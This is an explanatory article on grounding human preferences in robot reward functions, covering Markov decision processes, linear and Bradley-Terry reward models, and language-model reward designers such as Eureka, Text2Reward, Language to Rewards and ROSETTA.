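# Information sources that ground human preferences in robot reward design

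## Reward functions, preferences and the information that links them

Reward design means specifying what counts as good behaviour for a learning robot. In reinforcement learning, the robot tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and a reward function scores each one. This function may be a short program or a learned model. Training then changes the robot's behaviour to maximize the total score. Engineers have mostly written reward functions by hand, with much trial and error. Language models now write some of them, at times from a sentence or two by someone who has never seen the code.

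A *preference* is what a person wants of the robot's behaviour, whether they state it, show it by a choice or imply it by what they do. A short instruction leaves out a lot of information. Someone who tells a robot to go slower has a speed in mind, or at least knows that the last run was too fast, but neither is in the instruction. *Grounding* a preference means linking it to things the reward function can compute, such as an object's position or a joint's speed. The information needed to do this can come from the simulator's code, a record of what the robot just did, earlier requests, a camera, or a question to the person. Researchers disagree about which of these are enough.

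### What training maximises

The usual formal model is the Markov decision process. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) introduces it with the example of a robot reaching for an object on a desk. The *state* is a full description of the world at one moment, here the positions and velocities of the robot and the object. An *action* is a control command. The *transitions* give the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action. The *reward* is a number for each step, perhaps positive when the gripper gets close to the object and negative when it hits an obstacle. "Markov" means that the state contains enough information that also knowing the past would not improve a prediction of what comes next.

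One run from start to finish is a trajectory, with the symbol ξ, and its reward is normally the sum over its steps:

R(ξ) = r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_T, a_T)

A policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, and reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. This search uses the reward function without consulting the person, so if the function omits what they asked for, more training makes the robot better at a different task.

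*RDA* (2026), which concerns an automated reward designer, separates the reward function R from the score S used to judge the resulting policy. A learning algorithm trains the policy using only R, and S then compares the policy's behaviour with the instruction. The automated designer's goal is to find the R whose trained policy earns the highest S.

*LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured task success and preference satisfaction separately for six vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into arm movements. Each prompt added a preference to a task, such as avoiding a certain object or picking up a mug by its handle. The strongest model, π0.5, completed 97.5% of the tasks with a preference about motion and 100% of those with a preference about how to perform a skill, but its satisfaction scores were only 24.38% and 25%. A successful run could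 earn 0, ¼, ¾ or 1 for the preference, so these averages are exactly what a model would score if every successful run earned ¼. When the preference changed which object or place was the right target, success and satisfaction were both 19.12%, presumably because the robot could not complete the task without satisfying the preference.

These models learned from demonstrations rather than a reward function and were not trained on the benchmark's preferences, so the figures provide little evidence about how good reward design is. They do show that a nearly perfect success rate can provide almost no information about the person's preferences. The arm was also capable of better, since a version of the same model reached 85% satisfaction on motion and 77% on skills after fine-tuning on demonstrations that followed the preferences.

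Success under reward code can also differ from what a person wants. In *ROSETTA*, Srivastava, Wang and colleagues built a system that writes reward code from people's unedited requests. When the phrasing was unusual, the system sometimes returned the previous reward function almost unchanged. The robot then trained to a high success rate on the old task, because the success rate counts the runs that meet the condition in the code. In another case, one person wanted the robot to push the ball along the table to a spot beside the bin. Some policies scored well by picking the ball up and placing it there, but the person chose a video of a gentle, ineffectual push with a success rate of zero. Only 66% of the policies that people chose in the study had the highest success rate among those on offer.

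### Linear rewards and the Bradley-Terry model

To learn or adjust a reward, one needs a form for it. The commonest simple form describes each trajectory by a list of measured properties, its features φ(ξ), and gives each feature a weight:

R_w(ξ) = w · φ(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + … + w_nφ_n(ξ)

A feature might be the closest the gripper came to a cup. The sign of its weight determines whether more is better, and the size determines how much the feature matters relative to the others. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, defend the linear form partly because people can read it. They also cite a 2000 argument by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell that linear rewards keep the computation feasible and that any nonlinearity can go into the features. For example, if large speeds are much worse than moderate ones, the square of the speed can be a feature. Shi and Knox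 also point out that only the direction of the weight vector w matters, since doubling every weight doesn't change how trajectories rank.

Having the right features does not guarantee a good reward function. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a language model wrote a reward for a simulated walker and correctly identified forward speed, uprightness and torso height as the three relevant quantities. But its formula penalised walking faster than 1 metre per second and standing taller than 1.2 metres, though neither is a mistake in that task. It also rewarded the walker for not walking.

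People find it hard to state weights, and easier to say which of two runs they liked. The Bradley-Terry model connects the two. It makes the chance of preferring trajectory A to trajectory B depend only on the difference in their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

The probability is one half when the rewards are equal and approaches 1 as A's reward increases relative to the other option's. Many versions multiply the rewards by a coefficient β, which is large for a person who chooses consistently and small for one whose answers are close to random.

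In an invented example, a robot arm sits at a table with a ball, two bins and a cup. The reward has two features: whether the ball ends in the left bin (1 or 0), with a weight of 2, and the gripper's average speed in metres per second, with a weight of −5. In two runs, A and B, the ball lands in the left bin, but the gripper averages 0.6 m/s in A and 0.2 m/s in B.

R(A) = 2 × 1 − 5 × 0.6 = −1

R(B) = 2 × 1 − 5 × 0.2 = 1

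The difference is 2, so with β at 1 the chance that the person prefers B is 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or about 0.88. Doubling the weights to 4 and −10 raises this to 0.98. The person is more likely to prefer the slow run in both cases, but the larger weights make the choices more consistent. Shi and Knox can ignore the length of w because their method treats each answer as exact.

Learning from comparisons reverses the calculation, inferring the weights from the answer. If the robot starts out thinking that speed weights of −5 and +5 are equally likely, one choice of B raises the probability of −5 to 88%. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) explains that, without noise, a comparison cuts the space of possible linear rewards in half; here it rules out every positive speed weight. It gives no information about the weight on the left bin, because the ball landed there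 both times and that term cancels. A property missing from the feature list never enters the difference in reward, which is the basis of a proof that the robot cannot learn about it from comparisons.

### Interpretation and expression

Suppose someone watches this arm over an afternoon and makes five ordinary requests: "put the ball in the left bin", "move more slowly", "no, the other one", "pause above the ball first" and "keep the wet gripper off the cup". These requests can pose quite different difficulties for a reward designer, human or machine.

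*Interpretation* is working out what the words refer to, such as which bin is meant or what "slower" is compared with. *Expression* is whether the reward function can compute what was meant once that is known. This distinction can be made exact with a function from Jeon and colleagues. Because rewards apply to trajectories, the function maps a sentence like "Do not go over the water" to the trajectories that fit it. (They call it a grounding function, a narrower use of the word.) Interpretation is then finding the right set of trajectories, and expression is whether any weights rank the trajectories inside that set above those outside it. If a trajectory inside the set and one outside it have identical features, no weights can do this, because w · φ is the same for both.

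The instruction "Put the ball in the left bin" is fairly easy to turn into a reward function. A simulator of the scene has positions for the ball and each bin, so the reward can increase as the ball gets closer to the target bin. The remaining ambiguity is whose left is meant, since a person facing the arm sees the bins the other way round.

The difficulty with "No, the other one" is working out what it refers to. If the last request was about the left bin, it means the right bin, but the objects on the table don't show that. Once that is clear, the reward only needs a new target position. Srivastava and colleagues give a nearly identical case, "other one actually" after "red on top", and remark that even a human could not interpret it without the earlier request.

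"Move more slowly" is easy to express in a reward function because simulators track speed, but deciding how much slower is harder. *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024) deals with requests of this kind, in which a person watches a trajectory and says how to improve it in one respect, for instance "move farther from the stove". The words give a direction and the trajectory gives the starting point, but neither specifies how far to go. When a participant in the *ROSETTA* study complained that the arm was going way too fast, the resulting code subtracted 0.5 from the reward at every step where the speed exceeded 0.02. The complaint didn't include a speed limit, so the language model had to choose one.

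The instruction "pause above the ball first" is clear enough, apart from how long and how high to pause, but it is hard to express in reward code that looks at one step at a time, as most does. A gripper at rest above the ball is in the same state whether it has just begun to pause or has been there for a minute, so each step of hovering earns the same reward. If the code rewards hovering, the highest-scoring run hovers until time runs out, unless delivering the ball earns more per step. The policy has a similar problem, because the robot needs to wait in that state at one moment and move on from it at another. Adding a flag to the state that records "has already paused" solves both problems. So does scoring the run as a whole. Bıyık notes that a trajectory's reward need not be a sum over steps, and "paused before grasping" can be a feature of a complete run, though a score that arrives only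 at the end gives the robot much less to learn from.

The pause is a small instance of a general limit. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) considers three ways of defining a task and proves by counterexample that, for each, there are environments and tasks for which no Markov reward function exists. A Markov reward depends on the current step and not on the history. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives exact conditions for when such a reward can express three classes of task: those that balance several objectives, those that are sensitive to risk, and "modal" tasks, which concern what could happen as well as what does. A Markov reward may be unable to represent a task even when the task is precisely defined.

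"Keep the wet gripper off the cup" fails at expression for a simpler reason. Any listener understands it, but if the simulator has variables for position and speed and none for wetness, the features cannot distinguish a wet gripper touching the cup from a dry one doing the same. The designer could instead use a substitute, such as penalizing the gripper whenever it comes near the cup, but the robot would then also avoid lifting the cup with a dry gripper. Shi and Knox list "no measurable proxy exists" among the ways their procedure can fail, and advise breaking the objective into more concrete parts that do have one. That helps with a vague aim like comfort, but wetness is already concrete and the scene has no measurement of it.

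Some systems check whether the robot's observations can measure an objective before they write any code. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026), two language models play a stakeholder and a facilitator. They receive a description of the task and the robot's observations as Python code, discuss the objectives people might have, and decide which of these the observations can measure, and only those become features.

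### The sources of information

Jeon and colleagues surveyed the types of human behaviour from which robots had learned rewards by 2020, and showed that a general version of the choice model above covers them all. The model treats each behaviour as a choice among options, even when the options are implicit. For example, a person who presses the off switch could have done nothing, so pressing it indicates that they would rather the robot stop there than finish its run. On this view, even a reward function that a designer writes down is only evidence of what people want. The table also includes sources that describe the robot and its scene.

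| Source | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Environment code | The program for the scene: its objects, variables and rules, and often the current reward function |
| State description | The variables for the robot and scene at one moment, without the program |
| Trajectory | The states and actions of one run, such as how fast the arm moved and where the ball went |
| Interaction history | Earlier requests, earlier reward functions and the behaviour they produced |
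| Demonstration | A run that a person performs, or steers the robot through |
| Comparison | A person's pick between two or more runs |
| Correction or stop | A push on the arm in mid-run, or a press of the off switch |
| State of the world | The arrangement people have left behind, such as shoes lined up at a door |
| Images and video | What a camera records, including things the code has no variable for |
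| Answers to questions | What the person replies when the robot asks |

State descriptions can be very compact. In *Masked IRL* (2025), an arm hands over a coffee mug in a scene with a table, a laptop and a human, and the whole state is 19 numbers for the positions and rotations of the gripper, the objects and the person. A few of those numbers are enough to compute a reward for "Stay away from the laptop", but all 19 would not be enough for a preference that depends on whether the gripper is wet.

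Environment code holds far more information, but part of its value depends on the simulator. *Bridging Language and Action* (2023), a survey of robots that follow language, lists weaknesses of code-written rewards, including their need for "privileged" simulator state, exact values that a physical robot cannot access directly. When Srivastava and colleagues moved their policies to a real arm, they had to estimate the cubes' positions from a single camera image to fill in the state variables.

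## The case that environment code and state descriptions are enough

A reward function written as a program can use only the variables that the simulator provides. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Eureka* that the source code only has to expose the environment's state and action variables, because any reward function is a function of them. If the code already has a position for the ball, a position for each bin and a method that checks whether the gripper is holding something, grounding a request means choosing from these and combining them in a formula.

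The list doesn't contain common knowledge about tasks, such as the fact that an arm has to reach a ball before it can carry it, but a language model can supply this. In *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 as the language model and told a simulated four-legged robot to head towards the sun, early in the morning. The right answer was to face east. The prompt offered four compass directions and didn't mention sunrise, so GPT-4 must have learned the connection in training.

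Some evidence also suggests that choosing the variables is the easy part of reward design. Ma and colleagues let their system start from reward functions that human experts had written, and it improved on them in every task they tried, whether the original was good or bad. They hypothesize that people generally know which variables matter, which is mostly common sense, but are worse at building rewards from them. Yu and colleagues add that people tend to describe outcomes ("robot standing up") rather than motor commands ("applying 15 Nm to hip motor"). Rewards also describe outcomes, so an instruction is closer to a reward than to a motor command.

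The argument is almost true by definition when it comes to expressing a preference as a reward function, because information about a person can't help if the function has no variable for what they want. When it comes to interpreting the preference, the argument assumes that the names in the code and a language model's common knowledge are enough to work out what someone meant.

The approach began with three systems from 2023 and 2024, all using GPT-4, that relied on environment code and state descriptions being enough to design rewards. They differ in how they present the environment. Eureka puts raw source code in the prompt. *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses a compact description in Python classes. Yu and colleagues use a fixed set of reward terms whose parameters the model fills in.

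### Two requests as reward code

The arm with the ball, the two bins and the cup can show what such a system has to do. Suppose it has just made a run at an average of 0.6 metres per second, and the person says "put the ball in the left bin" and "move more slowly". An invented description of the scene, in the style of Text2Reward's prompts, might look like this:

```python
class TableEnv:
    self.ball: RigidObject
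    self.left_bin: RigidObject
    self.right_bin: RigidObject
    self.cup: RigidObject
    self.bin_radius = 0.06                    # metres
    self.robot: Arm

class RigidObject:
    self.position: np.ndarray[(3,)]           # metres

class Arm:
    self.gripper_position: np.ndarray[(3,)]   # metres
    self.gripper_velocity: np.ndarray[(3,)]   # metres per second
    self.joint_velocity: np.ndarray[(7,)]     # radians per second
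    def is_holding(self, obj) -> bool
```

A language model could then return this function, which the training algorithm calls at every step:

```python
def compute_reward(self, action) -> float:
    to_ball = np.linalg.norm(self.robot.gripper_position - self.ball.position)
    to_bin = np.linalg.norm(self.ball.position - self.left_bin.position)
    speed = np.linalg.norm(self.robot.gripper_velocity)
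    too_fast = max(0.0, speed - 0.2)

    # ball in the left bin and released
    if to_bin < self.bin_radius and not self.robot.is_holding(self.ball):
        return 5.0 - 5.0 * too_fast

    reach = 1.0 - np.tanh(5.0 * to_ball)
    place = 1.0 - np.tanh(5.0 * to_bin)
    return reach + 2.0 * place - 5.0 * too_fast
```

The `np.linalg.norm` calls compute distances and speeds. The expression 1 − tanh(5d) equals 1 when the distance d is zero and falls towards 0 as d grows, so the reward rises a little with each centimetre the distance shrinks. If the gripper is 0.1 m from the ball and the ball is 0.4 m from the bin, `reach` and twice `place` add up to 0.61. At 0.6 m/s the speed penalty is 5 × 0.4 = 2, so the total reward for the step is −1.39. At 0.2 m/s there is no penalty, and the total is 0.61.

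| Words | Part of the code | Where the link comes from |
|---|---|---|
| "the ball" | `self.ball.position` | A name in the description |
| "the left bin" | `self.left_bin.position` | A name in the description |
| "put … in" | `to_bin < self.bin_radius`, with the ball not held | Common knowledge that putting something down includes letting go |
| (unsaid) | `to_ball` | Common knowledge that the arm must reach the ball first |
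| "move" | `self.robot.gripper_velocity` | A choice, since joint speeds would also fit |
| "more slowly" | `speed - 0.2` | A guess; the description gives the unit but no number |

Without the condition that the gripper release the ball, a run that ended with the gripper still holding the ball inside the bin would score as well as one that released it, so training would not favor letting go.

Most of this fits the argument that code and state descriptions are enough. The two weak points are again whose left is meant and how much slower the robot should go. Whose left is meant depends on the name the programmer chose in the code, and the slower speed has to be guessed because there is no record of the last run.

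### Raw source code: Eureka

Eureka's prompt contains a task description and part of the simulator's source code. The description usually comes from the benchmark itself, for example "to make the humanoid run as fast as possible". A script extracts the function that computes the robot's observations, which for the humanoid includes the torso's position and velocity, the joint angles and the forces on its sensors. The prompt leaves out the rest of the simulator and any reward function an expert has already written. Leaving these out saves money and context length, and should let the same prompt work with other simulators. Nobody has to write anything by hand for a new task, as long as the simulator keeps its observation code in one place.

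The other instructions are the same for every task. The one that Ma and colleagues mark as most important limits the reward code's inputs to attributes of the given environment class.

The model returns a complete Python function of any form, along with a breakdown of the reward into its components. Eureka then searches for a better one:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 candidate reward functions.
2. A learning algorithm trains a policy with each candidate that runs.
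3. A fitness function scores each policy. This is the task's true measure of success, such as how far the humanoid moved forward, and it plays the same part as the score S in *RDA*. The model can see the scores but not change the function.
4. The best candidate goes back into the prompt, with a text summary of how each component of its reward changed during training, and GPT-4 writes 16 new versions.

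Ma and colleagues did five runs per task, with five rounds in each run, so each task used up to 400 reward functions. Each run took less than a day on eight A100 GPUs.

Eureka reports that its rewards outperformed expert-written ones on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, which covered 10 kinds of robot, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. In the breakdown by benchmark, its rewards equalled or beat the expert ones on all nine tasks in one benchmark and on 15 of the 20 two-handed tasks in another. That makes 24 of 29, or 83%, so the reported figure seems to count ties as wins.

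The comparison favoured the experts in that they were the researchers who had designed the tasks, and the learning algorithm's settings had been tuned to suit their rewards. But Eureka could make hundreds of queries to the same score that later decided the comparison. The result is therefore strong evidence that a language model can turn variables into a good reward when there is already a way to measure success, but weaker evidence that it can do so when the only guide to success is a person's request.

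A smaller experiment tested state descriptions in a second simulator, MuJoCo, where the humanoid's observation is an array of 376 numbers. The prompt included a commented list of what the numbers mean. Entry 22, for example, is the torso's forward velocity in metres per second. The instructions were otherwise unchanged, except for one tip about array software. The resulting policy ran at 7.68, compared with 5.92 with the official reward. This is only one task, but well-named variables evidently weren't necessary as long as the list explained the numbers.

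Eureka also did not depend entirely on the best model of the time. It performed worse with the weaker GPT-3.5 but still matched or beat the experts on most tasks in the first benchmark.

### A description in Python classes: Text2Reward

In Text2Reward, an expert on the simulator writes the description. It lists the robot and objects as Python classes, with a type for each attribute and comments that explain units and meaning. One line gives half the width of a cube as 0.02 metres, and another lists a method that checks whether the gripper has grasped an object. Xie and colleagues chose this format because it is shorter than a full list of variables and because language models are trained on a great deal of Python.

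The prompt also lists the usual parts of a manipulation reward, such as the distance from the gripper to the object and a penalty on large actions. It leaves out the simulator's source code and the expert's reward for the task. One version adds a worked example. The system retrieves it from a library of instructions paired with tested reward code, choosing the pair whose instruction is most similar to the new one.

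The output is again a free-form function. The system runs it in an interpreter and sends any error messages back to the model, which cut the share of faulty code from 10% to almost zero. It then trains a policy with the corrected function. The system does not use evolutionary search, and the model receives no fitness score unless someone reports on the training.

On 13 of 17 simulated manipulation tasks, policies trained with this code matched or beat those trained with expert-written rewards in both success rate and learning speed. Text2Reward also produced six new movements for a one-legged hopper and a four-legged "ant", including flips, lying down and waving a leg. These tasks had no expert rewards, so Xie and colleagues watched 100 runs of each and agreed on which had succeeded. Success rates ranged from 94% to 100%.

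It is hard to tell how much of this came from the description of the environment, because expert knowledge also entered in other ways. For lifting a cube, the code that GPT-4 wrote after seeing a worked example has almost the same stages as the expert's reward, and the same term, 1 − tanh(5d), for approaching the cube. The code it wrote without an example adds up weighted terms. The form of the first version presumably came from the example, which was an expert's solution to a similar task.

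Some of the instructions also supplied part of the grounding. The instruction for turning on a tap defines the task as "finished when qpos of faucet handle is larger than target qpos". Few people outside robotics would mention `qpos`, this simulator's variable for a joint's position. The instruction for stacking cubes requires the upper cube to be still and the gripper to have let go, conditions that a reader of "put the ball in the left bin" must infer from common knowledge.

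### A fixed set of reward terms: Language to Rewards

Yu and colleagues gave the language model no environment code. Their system calls GPT-4 twice. The first call fills in a template to turn the instruction into a description of the motion, with lines such as the height of the robot's torso in metres, the direction it should face and how high each foot should be. The second call translates that description into function calls that set reward parameters. Neither call can add a term or invent an object that isn't on the list.

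The reward has the form

R(s, a) = −Σᵢ wᵢ · nᵢ(rᵢ(s, a, ψᵢ))

Each term rᵢ measures how far the robot is from a target ψᵢ, the function nᵢ turns this into a penalty that is smallest when rᵢ is zero, and wᵢ is a weight. For torso height, r is h − ψ, the actual height minus the desired one. The researchers wrote these terms in advance, and the model mainly chooses the targets. The template includes the torso heights the model needs, which are about 0.3 metres when the robot stands on four feet and about 0.65 metres when it stands upright on two. The model therefore turns an instruction to stand up like a human into a target height near 0.65 metres.

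A planner finds the movements and recalculates them at every control step. Since there is no policy to train, people can see the result at once and ask for changes. Yu and colleagues used this method to teach a robot to moonwalk with four instructions.

The system reliably handled 90% of 17 test tasks, nine with the four-legged robot and eight with an arm and a five-fingered hand. A baseline in which the language model combined ready-made skills, such as walking or closing the hand, handled 50%.

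The fixed terms are also the main weakness. Ma and colleagues adapted the method as a baseline for Eureka. It kept up on simple tasks, such as balancing a pole, but fell far behind on complex ones, even though it had terms taken from the experts' own rewards. Xie and colleagues also adapted it as a baseline, but could apply it effectively to only two of the tasks in one of their benchmarks, partly because it treats each object as a single point, which doesn't work for a swivel chair. Both teams replaced the planner with reinforcement learning, so they tested the method under conditions it wasn't built for. But Yu and colleagues accept that fixed terms make their system more stable and less flexible. For example, it can't express a reward that changes over time.

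Whoever writes the template decides which preferences the reward can express. If the template has no line for how close the hand may come to a cup, the language model can't include that preference in the reward, even if it interprets the request correctly. Text2Reward's classes have the same limitation, though the model can combine the variables they list in new ways.

### Later systems and the previous subtask

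In *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trace the later work back to Eureka and Text2Reward. One successor, CARD, uses recorded trajectories to improve reward code without training a new policy in every round. PROF extends the method to learning from existing data, and another system generates reward functions from video demonstrations. *Reward Evolution with Graph-of-Thoughts* (2025) continues the work on evolving rewards with language models. Tayal and colleagues also point out that a more detailed verbal description doesn't necessarily improve grounding. Grounding depends on how precisely the words map to things the agent can compute, which fits the case for code.

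GPT-4 is now an old model, and faulty syntax is much less of a problem than it was in 2023. But a better model still can't use information that is missing from its prompt and reward function. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) shows the problems this can cause. The paper's agents choose among *options*, which are subtasks of several steps, such as fetching a box of food. A high-level policy picks the next option and a low-level policy carries it out.

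The prompt closely follows Eureka's. It includes the rule that reward code may use only attributes of the given environment class, and it omits the code for the task reward, giving only its approximate size. The researchers had to prepare more by hand, copying in definitions from other files and adding an example where the observations were hard to interpret. The model must also not store anything between calls, so the reward can't keep its own record of what has happened.

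The main change is in what the reward functions receive:

| Reward function | Inputs |
|---|---|
| Flat | State, action |
| Low-level | State, current option, action |
| High-level | State, previous option, next option |

In one of the three simulated worlds, an agent delivers food and medical supplies in a disaster area. The stated preference is to keep delivering one kind until none is left. The map shows what remains and where the agent is, but not what it delivered last. Qian and colleagues turn this into a short proof. If two different subtasks can end in exactly the same state, and a person wants a different continuation after each, a flat reward function can't distinguish the two cases because its inputs are identical. The high-level function can, because it also receives the previous option. The "has already paused" flag for the arm above the ball solves the same problem in the same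 way.

For each setting, GPT-4o wrote 24 candidate rewards. The next table gives the share of policies that followed the preference about order as well as possible, counting only those that completed the task.

| World | Preference | Flat reward | Hierarchical reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster area | Finish one kind of supply before switching | 12.5% | 76.9% |
| Household | Alternate between apples and eggs | 0% | 87.5% |
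| Cooking game | Chop ingredients in a given order | 10% | 92.9% |

The samples are small, since the last row compares 1 policy out of 10 with 13 out of 14. But a second experiment, in which experts wrote flat rewards by hand, helps to explain the gap. None of the resulting policies fully followed the preference in the first two worlds, but all of them did in the cooking game, where the state shows what has already been chopped. So the first two worlds lacked the necessary information, and no programmer could have made up for that. The information was available in the cooking game, but the language model failed to write the complicated code needed to use it.

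When information about the last delivery was missing, GPT-4o often referred to variables for it that did not exist. In some candidates, it guessed what the agent had delivered from the agent's position. The prompt included the rule "only attributes of the given class", but the model still made up variables. A filter later removed code that broke the rule.

Thirty people, 15 for each of two worlds, also rated videos of the agents from 1 to 5. The hierarchical agents averaged 4.76 for keeping to one kind of supply, while the flat ones averaged 2.42. For the chopping order, the hierarchical agents averaged 4.47 and the flat ones 1.70.

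A defender of environment code can fairly call this a success, since adding one input fixed the problem. But that input is a record of what the agent just did, and the researchers knew to include it because they had written the preferences themselves. They had also sorted the preferences by whether they concerned the order of subtasks or how to do each one.

### Clear goals and accessible simulators

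The main objection is that these systems mostly start with a clear, fixed goal and a simulator that anyone can query. Eureka's automatic search needs a fitness function before it begins, so someone must already have defined success in code. Text2Reward's instructions can include the simulator's variable names. Even the preference about supplies in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* specifies what the agent should do when one kind runs out. Ordinary requests are rarely this complete, which is partly why Srivastava and colleagues compare ROSETTA with Eureka and Text2Reward.

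Ma and colleagues accept much of this. They write that the fitness function may not match what people intend and may not exist for open-ended tasks, so they let a person replace the automatic summary of training with comments in plain words. They tried this with the running humanoid, asking for a safer and more stable gait, and then showed 20 students two videos in random order. A large majority preferred the humanoid trained with the comments to the best one from the automatic search, even though it ran a bit slower and the task description had asked it to run as fast as possible.

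Feedback is a regular part of Text2Reward's design. "Humans seldom specify precise intent in a single interaction," Xie and colleagues write. Someone who wants a cabinet open may not think to mention that the robot should pull the handle rather than the edge of the door. After training, the user watches a video of the robot and says what to change. The next prompt contains the old code, a description of the result and the user's comment. An example in the version published in 2024 shows the comment "keep the chair standing" next to code that computes the chair's tilt and subtracts 5 when the tilt exceeds 0.2π, or 36 degrees.

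In one experiment, the instruction to lie down did not specify which way up the ant should be. A comment that its torso should be "top down, not bottom up" fixed this. In another, on stacking cubes, two rounds of feedback raised the success rate from zero to almost 100% when the prompt for the first reward included a worked example. The gain was smaller without the example.

These are good demonstrations, but neither tests how well the systems work with comments from people who didn't build them. Xie and colleagues acted as the users themselves, though they looked only at the videos and learning curves. The comments on the humanoid's gait also came from the research team, in deliberately informal language, and the 20 students only chose between finished videos.

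The replies about simulators are more limited. Ma and colleagues note that an interface could supply the state information when the source code is unavailable, and the MuJoCo test suggests that a documented list of variables may be enough. Xie and colleagues ran their policies for picking up and stacking cubes on a real arm, and Yu and colleagues did something similar with pushing and grasping. Like Srivastava and colleagues, both had to estimate object positions from cameras. Yu and colleagues also had to add a reward term for steady movement because the planner had found manoeuvres too dynamic for the hardware. In each case, the system still relied on a simulator to find the behaviour.

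The feedback experiments better support the claim that the existing variables are enough to express a preference than the claim that the environment code is enough to reveal it. The reward code could compute the ant's orientation from the start, so it needed no new variables to express the person's comment. But nothing in the environment code could have indicated which way up the person wanted the ant to lie, and that information came from someone who had watched it lie down the wrong way.

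## The case that earlier requests and observed behaviour are needed

Much feedback, like the comment about the ant, responds to something the robot has just done. People who have watched a robot attempt a task seldom describe the whole task again. They say things like "more slowly" or "the other one", whose meaning depends partly on what the robot did and what the person asked for earlier. A system without a record of these has to guess what the person means.

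A system that receives only the sentence and the simulator's source code must sometimes guess wrong. If the arm with the two bins uses the left bin one day and the right bin the next, "no, the other one" means a different bin each time, but the system receives the same input on both days. It has no basis for changing its answer, and the same answer can't be right both times. Qian and colleagues used this reasoning against flat reward functions, and here it applies to whoever writes the reward.

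The argument doesn't show how common such requests are, and interpreting them may require only a very short record. In the case of the two bins, one sentence stating the current goal would be enough.

Researchers were already using context to infer rewards from language before language models wrote reward code. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020) splits a free-form comment into a sentiment score and the features it is about, then infers the reward by regressing the sentiment on those features. "Way too fast" expresses negative sentiment about speed. "Good job" is positive but names no feature, so the only way to know what the person liked is to look at what the robot just did.

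*Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) considers the options a person had when they spoke. Someone booking a trip might say "I'd like the JetBlue flight". If that flight is also the most expensive, the choice alone could mean that they like expensive flights. Naming the airline suggests that it matters more, though it doesn't rule out a preference for expensive flights. The model assumes that people choose words both to lead the listener to the best available option and to describe their general preferences. Its reward estimates improved consistently over repeated interactions.

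### ROSETTA's three modules

ROSETTA, which Srivastava and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, builds a record of this kind into reward design. It extends Eureka's formal problem, in which the fitness score F stays fixed. In ROSETTA the score is F(t), the person's satisfaction after request t. Nobody can compute it in advance, and it may favour the opposite of what F(t−1) favoured.

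At each step, the person watches the latest policy and makes a request h(t). The system then writes a new reward function from that policy and the list {l(0), h(1), …, h(t)}, where l(0) is the original task description. The system aims to satisfy each request on the first attempt.

Three modules, each a set of prompts to a language model, do the work in turn.

| Module | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
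| Preference Grounding (GPT-4o) | Images from the latest run, the state variables for those images, a one-sentence task description, earlier preferences, the new comment | A summary of the run, a clear version of the request, a new one-sentence goal |
| Staging (GPT-4o) | Environment code, the task description, the summary of the run, the clarified request | A plan in words for rewarding each stage of the task |
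| Coding (o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model) | The plan, environment code, a summary of the simulator's documentation, the output of Preference Grounding, function headers, a checklist | Several versions of the reward function |

Preference Grounding first turns the run into text. For short tasks, it takes every fifth frame, and GPT-4o writes a caption from the image and the objects' coordinates. The model then describes the motion between consecutive captions. The coordinates are included because such models were poor at judging space and movement from images.

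A second prompt contains this account, the task sentence and the person's comment, with instructions to rewrite the comment unambiguously. In one worked example, the comment is "the block can go further" and the run showed a cube moving to the right, so the rewrite is an instruction to move the cube further to the right. The prompt also has a strict rule that people never refer to anything outside the video, so an unfamiliar word must be another name for something in it. This rule is often useful, but it would mislead the model if someone said "do it the way you did on Monday".

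This prompt has no separate place for earlier requests, so it includes them only in condensed form, as part of the task sentence. A third prompt is used to rewrite that sentence whenever a request adds to the task or changes it, but the sentence stays the same if a comment is only about how well the robot performed. A request like "smoother, please" may therefore remain only in the reward code it led to.

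The Staging module plans in ordinary language because a few words can change a whole task without mentioning any of the steps. For "nestle the ball into the bin", its plan included a stage that rewards placing the ball in the corner of the bin, within a tight tolerance. The environment code helps the module match words to variables and account for the scene's physical limits. This code includes the current reward function, so the module also receives a record of how the system handled the last request. Because it doesn't receive the images or the original comment, it can't easily catch a mistake in the rewrite.

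The Coding module's checklist gives general advice on rewards, such as that the reward should rise gradually as the robot approaches its target, that a stage should earn reward only after the stages it depends on are complete, and that target positions should allow for the thickness of a bin's walls. After the first draft, follow-up questions repeat parts of this advice, and each revision produces another version of the reward function. The system trains up to three of the versions in each set. The person picks the video they like best, and the reward function behind it becomes the starting point for their next request.

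### Tracing "no, get it to the center"

Srivastava and colleagues use one exchange to explain why the grounding step is necessary. A robot was pushing a ball towards a target under a reward function that already aimed for the centre. A person had asked, "can it start further back?" and, after watching the next run, said "no, get it to the center".

| Words | Meaning | Where the link comes from |
|---|---|---|
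| "it" | The ball, `self.obj` | The scene, where the ball is the only thing to move |
| "center" | The centre of `self.target` | The scene |
| "get" | Push | The current task |
| "no" | The run failed, but the goal is still right | The run, together with the current goal |
| (unsaid) | Keep starting further back | The earlier request |

The rewritten request states that the robot failed to push the ball to the centre of the target, and that it should do so while still starting further back. This leaves the other two modules with an ordinary reward-design problem, since the simulator has positions for the ball and the target.

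The word "no" is the hardest part to interpret. A system that had the earlier words but no record of the run could take "no" as withdrawing the request to start further back. The video makes this reading less likely because it shows the ball missing the centre. A system that had the video without the earlier words could tell that the ball had missed, but it wouldn't know that the longer approach was deliberate and might shorten it to make the push easier.

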